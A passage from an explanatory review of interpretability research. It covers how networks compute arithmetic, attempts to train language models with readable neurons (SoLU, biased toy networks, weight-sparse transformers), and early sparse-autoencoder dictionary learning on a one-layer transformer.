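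They assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. However, they defined the types after looking at the neurons, and assigned a neuron to a type if its strongest inputs overlapped enough with those the rule predicted.

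The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that fires for even totals follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that fires for totals between 150 and 180 resembles part of a much longer wave. The accounts differ on whether the neurons together carry out one procedure. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance with the real inputs. That is a good result for a large model, but the explanation is much less complete than the one for the small network.

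Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a rule for its last digit. Anthropic researchers found this in 2025 with the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which maps how features influence one another on a given prompt. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicated that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. The same feature helped the model predict the year in a journal citation, where it had to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

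This division of labor resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. Language models therefore use remainders too, but the small network did not have to estimate the size of the answer, and its five frequencies all performed the same kind of computation. The last-digit feature in Haiku also looks more like an entry in a memorized addition table than a rotation.

### Grokking, remainders and carries

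The sudden jump does not seem to recur when models learn from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues found that both the waves and the readability of remainders developed smoothly. Nikankin and colleagues saw the rules in Pythia-6.9B accumulate gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Grokking occurred when Fu and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter transformer for about 1,000 passes over the same three-digit sums, but only in one of two runs with the same optimizer, and the other never learned to generalize. Repeating a small set of examples therefore seems to matter more than the size of the network.

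The models did not develop readable remainders on those three-digit sums, where every number was a single token. They did when the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split each number into groups of three digits. Each group in the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, so the task contains modular addition. The number base determined which remainders appeared. They were modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15.

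A language model does not have to use a circle that matches the problem's cycle, even for problems that wrap around. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Long sums also require carrying, which the small network's task did not. In the model of carrying errors described in *Close enough?* (2026), noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary and leaves the answer to a ten-digit sum off by one.

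## Attempts to train networks with readable neurons

Nanda and colleagues could read their modular addition network because its task follows a simple formula. Predicting text follows no such formula, and many neurons in language models have no obvious meaning. Researchers can search a trained model's activations for interpretable directions, for example with sparse autoencoders. They have also tried to change the architecture or the training so that polysemantic neurons never form. If that worked, they could read circuits directly from the neurons and weights. But if networks use one neuron for several features because doing so lowers the loss, preventing it should make them perform worse.

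### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of the MLP layer. In an ordinary layer, a neuron's activation depends only on its own input. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, it also depends on the inputs to the other neurons:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ)

The function multiplies each input by its softmax, which is its share of the total after all the inputs are exponentiated. Large inputs therefore suppress small ones, and a signal spread over many neurons shrinks.

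| Inputs to four neurons | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |

The input vectors in the first two rows both have length 4. The one concentrated on a single neuron keeps nearly all of its length, while the one spread over four neurons shrinks to length 1. This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

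Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. These models performed like ordinary ones of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the researchers compared 60 random neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at the texts that activated it most, and called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of the neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference that could easily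 be due to chance with only 60 neurons from each model.

SoLU helped most in early layers, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text. In late layers, some neurons helped produce words that span several tokens. One fired on "st" and raised the logit of "rag", the next token in "stragglers".

However, LayerNorm may have let the other features back in. Its output stays the same if every input shrinks by the same factor, so it cancels the division in the SoLU formula:

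LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · e^x)

The division therefore changes the activations that researchers inspect before LayerNorm, but not the model's later computations. The exponential still lets a strongly active neuron suppress a feature spread across many neurons. But when no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm can restore the spread-out feature to full size.

One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among about a thousand examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the explanation. The recovery in performance also fits, and Elhage and colleagues took it as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

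The readability scores have a related weakness, because the raters saw only strong activations. They would have rated a neuron readable if it had one strong meaning and several weak ones. Many neurons in the absolute-value network would have passed for this reason. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, particularly for judging architectures that push strong activations towards a single meaning.

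### Steering a toy network with its biases

In a toy network, researchers can test a neuron on every feature, including those that activate it only weakly. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated 512 features, of which about eight were active in each input. They compressed these into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, which put the features in superposition. They then trained a network with 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, to recover the original 512. To test the neurons, they presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total activation.

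Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that just missed the threshold. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features, and the researchers could not work out what algorithm those neurons carried out.

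The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them at zero in response to weak interference, much as in the toy model of superposition.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. At first no neuron fired, so training had nothing to adjust. They gradually shrank the biases towards zero until neurons became active, and stopped shrinking them halfway through training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. Penalizing activations directly, a more standard method, worked about as well.

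Even these networks kept 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs. Together they computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. When a feature had two monosemantic neurons, the pair worked together to distinguish the feature's actual presence from interference.

These results show that training can produce polysemantic neurons even when an equally good monosemantic solution exists. But the toy network had plenty of neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases did slightly worse than the others. When about 128 features, twice the number of inputs, were active at once, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Adding neurons also takes more compute, and when the researchers tried to save some by removing connections at random, the loss rose considerably.

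### The one-neuron counterexample

Anthropic researchers then tried to prevent polysemantic neurons in models trained to predict tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports several attempts to make neurons fire less often, including models with a layer in which only one neuron fired at a time. Such a layer can't represent extra features through combinations of neurons, so it has no superposition, but its neurons were still polysemantic.

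Their explanation starts with a model with a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model can give one set of next-token probabilities when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't.

Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct token a probability of p. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss in that case. In the other three quarters of cases, it can only give B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each, for a loss of ln 3. The average is

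¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two possibilities left, whether the neuron fires or not. It gives each a probability of 1/2, and the average loss is

½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron wins, even though it leaves the model unable to tell A from B.

| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
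| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy falls by exactly the amount of information the neuron provides, and a neuron that fires half the time provides the most. Its advantage over a neuron that fires for only one feature grows with the number of features. With 100 equally likely features, a neuron for one of them lowers the loss by only 0.056, because it rarely fires. A neuron that fires for 50 of them lowers it by 0.693, about 12 times as much.

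Squared error is different. Suppose the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the neuron fires only for A, there is no error for A, but each of the other features has an error of

(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3

and three quarters of this is 1/2. If the neuron fires for A or B, the error is always (1/2)² + (1/2)², which is also 1/2. The two solutions tie, and small differences between the features can decide which is better. For example, if A occurs 40 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each, firing only for A gives a squared error of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for firing on A or B. Cross-entropy would then be the same for both. Jermyn and colleagues trained on squared error, which may help to explain why monosemantic solutions cost them nothing.

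Bricken and colleagues argue that the problem extends to large layers, because the same choice arises for each neuron in a layer where only one fires at a time. They concluded that architectural changes could not make language models fully monosemantic and turned to dictionary learning after training, where they could use squared error. However, the counterexample depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, each of the four features could have its own neuron, and the loss could fall to zero. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how many useful features the text contains and how many neurons the model has for them.

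### Eight neurons at a time

More recently, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, but the model kept only the eight highest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. The training objective was ordinary next-token prediction.

The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used the description to sort 20 new excerpts into those that activated the neuron and those that did not. It was right 87 per cent of the time for these neurons, compared with 61 per cent for those of an ordinary model with the same loss and 67 per cent for those of an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50 per cent.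 The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found a specific meaning for every one, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

Small groups of neurons could reproduce individual predictions. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" at least 95 per cent of the probability that the whole model gave it. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer met the same standard.

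Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. Compressing readable neurons into a smaller layer can therefore produce polysemantic ones, but the researchers imposed this compression, and ordinary models may develop polysemantic neurons in a different way.

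These results make the approach look more promising than Bricken and colleagues expected, but they do not refute the counterexample. A description can be 87 per cent accurate and still miss a neuron's second meaning. Children's stories also probably contain far fewer features than general text. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss.

Extra neurons need not add much computation if the model uses few of them at a time. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced the MLP layers with large pools of neurons and a small network that selects a few for each token. The selected neurons have no activation function, so their combined effect is a linear map once the selection is known. Models of up to 4 billion parameters were competitive with other designs given the same training compute. Schug studied readability only in a four-layer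 model trained on children's stories, where the network selected similar neurons for related words, such as the names of characters. This is weaker evidence of readability than finding a single meaning for each neuron.

### Transformers with few weights

A neuron that rarely fires can still connect to everything else in the model, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

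A neuron that represents two unrelated things needs input and output weights for both, so sharing a neuron uses up scarce connections. Keeping most weights at zero also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues call the stream's dimensions channels.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They replaced the activation of everything outside the circuit with its average over the training data. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit from the full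 model severely impaired its performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark is a single token, so there is one token for double quotes and one for single quotes. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both tokens and so detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
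2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for positions where the detector is active, and so attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the other neuron to the current position. A positive value raises the logit of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections in all, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning throughout the training data.

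A circuit for nested lists provided a stronger test because Gao and colleagues could use it to predict mistakes. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens therefore give the same average as one among ten. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with the parts outside the circuit in place. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

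The researchers also partly explained how a model tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses that name to retrieve the type. This resembles the two-step circuit of an induction head. Each explanation took about a day of work, and the researchers had chosen the circuits because they looked simple.

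### Checking the circuits

Searching for the smallest circuit that performs a task can produce one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then ran the search on the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes.

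Some circuits also generalized differently from the model they came from. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could do just as well by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

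Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may produce larger but more faithful circuits. Drori's criticism is about the search for circuits and doesn't settle whether training with few weights makes a model easier to understand. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit, because predictions based on that circuit held in the full model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the predictions changed, without choosing any tasks. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent.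 The rule also had to keep working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of Drori's model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps by this measure, but most of the remaining weights had no short rule that passed the test. Also, a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

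### Cost and a link to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in these models are scattered. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks, but only about 60 trillion of other kinds.

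Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. Gao and colleagues could not extend this improvement beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe doing so as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models will ever match the most capable ones. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use them to learn which circuits to look for in larger models.

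Researchers could also use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair to make good predictions even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

The researchers then gave the ordinary model a string that opened with a double quote. They worked out how the sparse model's channel for quote type would have to change to indicate a single quote, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that the bridge found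 directions in the ordinary model that influence these predictions, but not that the ordinary model computes the predictions with the same few connections.

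## The one-layer transformer and the first readable dictionary

After failing to train a language model with readable neurons, Bricken and colleagues searched a model's activations for readable directions, without changing the model. They used dictionary learning, which takes a large set of activation vectors and looks for a list of directions called a dictionary. Each vector can be rebuilt by combining a few of these directions. The dictionary can contain more directions than there are neurons.

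For a long time the results were unreadable. Tom Henighan, an Anthropic researcher, told Steven Levy of Wired in May 2024 that early runs looked like "random garbage" until one named "Johnny" worked. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), published five months before the successful paper, describes months of experiments on real models as interesting but inconclusive. Some of the directions suggested simple hypotheses, but the researchers could not tell whether these directions were the model's real units or "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

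Part of the difficulty was choosing an algorithm. Standard dictionary learning methods overfitted, and Bricken and colleagues also worried that these methods were too powerful. Finding the sparsest combination of directions that produces a given vector is a hard search problem, and an algorithm that searches well enough might extract features that the model itself cannot. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes one pass through something very like an MLP layer instead of searching, so a model could plausibly extract any feature that an SAE can. But in May 2023 the researchers found SAEs more fragile than the standard methods and more sensitive to their settings.

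They also had no good way to tell whether a run had worked. Low reconstruction error is not enough, because a dictionary of meaningless directions can rebuild activations well if it uses many of them at once. Anthropic had proposed measuring how much information it takes to write down the dictionary and the strength of each entry on each input. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between information and error occurred when the dictionary had exactly as many entries as true features. On the real model, this measure did not track readability, and runs with hundreds of active entries per input could score better than sparser runs.

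Bricken and colleagues combined several rough checks. They read entries by hand, counted how often each one fired, looked at the reconstruction error and tested the method on toy data. Reading by hand could mislead, since some entries looked meaningless until somebody studied them more closely. Training on far more data clearly helped, making the entries "sharper", as did reviving entries that had stopped firing.

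### Known features in artificial data

There was already some reason to think SAEs could work. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, had used one to recover features they had put into the data themselves. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* describes their experiment. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made about 15 million vectors, each the sum of roughly five of these directions with random positive strengths. They gave the SAE only these vectors. To score it, they found the closest learned direction to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities.

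The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, although it was trained only to rebuild the sums from a few entries. It worked over a tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries from the true size up to about eight times as large. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that several other researchers, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, reproduced the result.

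The method worked much less well on a language model with 31 million parameters. Sharkey and colleagues had developed three ways to estimate the right dictionary size without knowing the true features. On the language model, one gave an estimate of about 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, another gave no clear estimate, and the third did not seem to work. They later suspected that they had severely undertrained the SAEs, which would fit Bricken and colleagues' findings about the amount of data.

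### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a vector of activations x and computes a longer list of numbers f, called latents. The decoder uses them to build an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(A(x − c) + b)

x′ = Df + c

A and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so D is the dictionary. Training minimizes the average of

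|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, with strength λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

Take again the layer of two neurons that represents French as (0.8, 0.6), dogs as (−0.6, 0.8) and recipes as (1, 0). An SAE with three latents can avoid mistaking an English recipe for French text. With c = 0, one possible encoder is

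French = ReLU(4x₁ + 3x₂ − 20)

dog = ReLU(−0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

recipe = ReLU(5x₁ − 20)

| Input | Activations | French | Dog | Recipe | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (4, 3) |
| Text about a dog | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (−3, 4) |
| English recipe | (5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (5, 0) |

The penalty steers training towards this kind of solution. A recipe latent of 6.25 and a dog latent of 3.75 could also produce the activations for French text, but those add up to 10, whereas the French latent alone is 5. The example is fragile, because French text with a strength of 4 would not get past the threshold of 20. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, directions can overlap much less, so the thresholds can be lower.

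The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active features are. If the right activation for a latent is 5, the loss at activation f is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2.

A latent that never fires is a further problem, because training has nothing to adjust and the latent stays dead. Bricken and colleagues paused four times during the first tenth of training and restarted every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps:

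1. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 activation vectors.
2. For each dead latent, they drew one of these vectors at random, favoring those with a high loss.
3. They made that vector, scaled to length 1, the latent's new direction in the dictionary.
4. They pointed its encoder weights the same way, but made them only a fifth as long as those of an average live latent.

A restarted latent therefore begins by firing weakly on the kind of input the SAE handles worst. Restarting latents too often made training unstable.

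### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. It had been trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of its neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron.

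One of the 4,096 latents responds to Arabic script. This is easy to check because Arabic characters have their own code ranges, so a program can recognize them. Only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25 per cent for its weakest activations and 98 per cent for activations above 5. The latent also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), on which another latent fired instead.

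To measure the latent's effect on the output, the researchers multiplied its direction by the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits. The tokens it raised most were Arabic characters and fragments of them, which matches the text the latent responds to. The SAE had no access to those weights during training, so this match is evidence that the model uses the direction and that the latent doesn't just describe patterns in the text. When the researchers subtracted the latent from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they fixed the latent at its highest value during text generation, the model produced Arabic text.

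No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. When the researchers looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron in the layer, they found only one in Arabic script across all the neurons. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. Anyone who studied this model one neuron at a time would almost certainly have missed the feature.

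Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They chose all four features because a program could check for them, so the results show that an SAE can find such features, but not that a typical latent is as clear.

### Scoring the other latents

For the rest of the dictionary, they relied on a blinded rating. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each could receive up to 14 points, based on confidence in an explanation, how well it fit the activations and the affected logits, and how specific it was. The examples came from the full range of activations. The earlier ratings of SoLU neurons had used only the strongest ones, which was a weakness.

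The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it rests on one rater, who had helped develop the method. The researchers also left out 460 latents that fired less than once in a million tokens or not at all. Strong activations fitted the explanations better than weak ones, which might mean that the learned directions were slightly off.

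A language model, Claude, then rated many more latents by writing a description of each from examples and using the description to predict activations on new text. These predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also predicted which tokens each latent or neuron would make more likely, and was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

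A control experiment complicates the first of these results. The researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix of the transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on its activations. The shuffled model's median latent was *more* readable than the trained model's, as measured by how well Claude could predict activations. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token, such as "file", which made them easy to describe. The researchers could make little sense of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similar automated scores for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers.

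A good score for what activates a latent is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, because text itself has plenty of structure. The tests on the output side are better evidence. For the shuffled model, Claude's guesses about which tokens a latent makes more likely were no better than chance.

### How much of the layer the dictionary captures

A dictionary of readable latents could still leave out most of what the layer does, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose. With a dictionary of 4,096 latents, it rose 21 per cent as much as it would have without the MLP layer, which means the dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5 per cent.

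These figures are less impressive than they look. Removing the layer badly degrades a model trained with it, so almost any substitute does well by comparison. In informal experiments, transformers trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similar percentages. The last few per cent may depend on a very large number of rare features. The reconstruction also uses every latent, including those nobody can explain.

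### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries had more latents that respond to base64. A dictionary of 512 latents had one, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit latent did less to raise the logits of further digits, because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text, a feature nobody had thought to look for.

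Other cases are harder to judge. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. The penalty may have caused this, because even if the model represented "the" and "physics" as two separate features, an SAE could often lower its penalty by using a single latent for the combination. But the model may itself represent the combination, which would allow sharper predictions than adding the logits for words that follow "the" to those for words common in physics. Bricken and colleagues think this second explanation is at least partly right.

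A model's features may come in tight clusters with similar effects on the output. A small dictionary would then give one latent per cluster, and a larger one would separate the members. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* compares dictionary size to a "knob" that sets the resolution. If the clustering idea is right, the exact size matters less than researchers had feared. It would also mean that the toy model of superposition failed to capture this clustering, since its features mostly pushed one another apart. Some features may even form a continuous range, with no definite number of features to find.

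With the artificial data, a dictionary eight times too large still recovered the same 512 directions. But in the one-layer transformer, larger dictionaries kept revealing finer distinctions, so it is unclear whether any of them contained the full set of features the model uses.

### The same latents in a second model

A latent is less likely to be an accident if it also appears in a separately trained model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained SAEs on it too. The Arabic latent's best match in the second model correlated with it at 0.91 across 41 million tokens. Over the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

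In NETtalk, too, groupings of activations agreed between training runs, but individual units did not. The comparison here somewhat favors latents, because each latent had 4,096 candidates to match and each neuron had only 512. The two transformers also shared the same architecture and data. The researchers found similar features in other work, including a base64 neuron in a SoLU model, but they did not measure how common such matches were.

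Latents that fire on the same text can have different output weights. For the Arabic pair, the correlation between their effects on the logits was only 0.23. Both raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but their effects on other tokens were small and mostly unrelated. In a more extreme case, two latents fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the logit of the full stop that comes next, and their effects on tokens that were already very unlikely hardly mattered. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that actually followed, latents that fired together usually helped with the same predictions.

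### What a single layer makes easier

Many of these checks depend on the model having only one layer. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to logits come after its neurons, so a latent's effect on the output is almost linear. Doubling the latent's activation roughly doubles its effect, and a researcher can calculate that effect from the weights. In a model with 50 layers, a latent in the tenth layer can change what dozens of later layers compute, and its effect may depend on everything else in the text.

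Feeding straight into the logits may also make the layer's features easier to find. The output step can only use directions, so the layer is likely to represent things as directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. A one-layer model probably also has fewer features, so a dictionary of practical size can cover a larger share of them.

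Every latent in this model both detects something in the text and helps predict what comes next. The base64 latent, for example, detects base64 and predicts more of it. In a middle layer of a deeper model, a feature could be an intermediate result that only feeds into another feature, with no obvious connection to the next token.

Latents in a single MLP layer can't feed into one another, so there are no circuits between them to trace. They can interact only through the text the model writes. For a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one latent fires on the words in capitals and promotes an underscore, and another fires on the underscore and promotes more capitals. A sequence of latents in one of the larger dictionaries seems to reproduce the legal phrase "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" from software licenses in the same way, which is surprisingly specific for a model with 512 neurons.

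### Nanda's replication and the rare latents

Neel Nanda repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model, with a smoother activation function than the ReLU, and summarized the results in a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues. A significant share of the latents were again interpretable. About 4 per cent of the latents could each be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4 per cent by a group of two to ten neurons. The other 92 per cent were spread across more neurons.

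However, more than half of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder weights of these rare latents almost all pointed in the same direction, so they tended to fire together. On one input, 95 per cent of them did. Yet their decoder directions were different, so they added different things to the reconstruction. Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant. Forcing a new SAE to avoid that direction produced another cluster of rare latents, which shared a different one.

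The 4,096-latent dictionary had a smaller cluster of this kind, about 7 per cent of its latents. Bricken and colleagues regard it as an artifact of training the SAE, partly because longer training killed off more of these latents. Nanda leaned against this view because the same direction appeared in SAEs trained from different random seeds. Both observations could be right if training pushes useless latents towards whatever direction makes them fire least often, since that direction would depend on the model's activations and not on the seed. Nobody had tested this explanation at the time, and the method is clearly not working as intended when half its dictionary is unexplained.

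### First results from deeper models

Some early evidence came from models with more layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the six-layer Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. They mostly studied the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues had studied neurons. They also used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. Nanda's replication suggests that this is a real restriction, since the encoder and decoder weights for a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

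Cunningham and colleagues also scored latents by how well a language model could predict their activations from GPT-4's descriptions. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions or directions from older statistical methods. By layer 4, one of the older methods scored about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage.

This could mean that SAEs work less well deeper in a model. The scoring could also be at fault, because GPT-4 was given only what activated a latent, and late latents may be easier to describe by what they do to the output. For instance, one latent in the last layer clearly predicted a closing parenthesis. The researchers removed latents in earlier layers one at a time and traced it back to ones that responded to things that often come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

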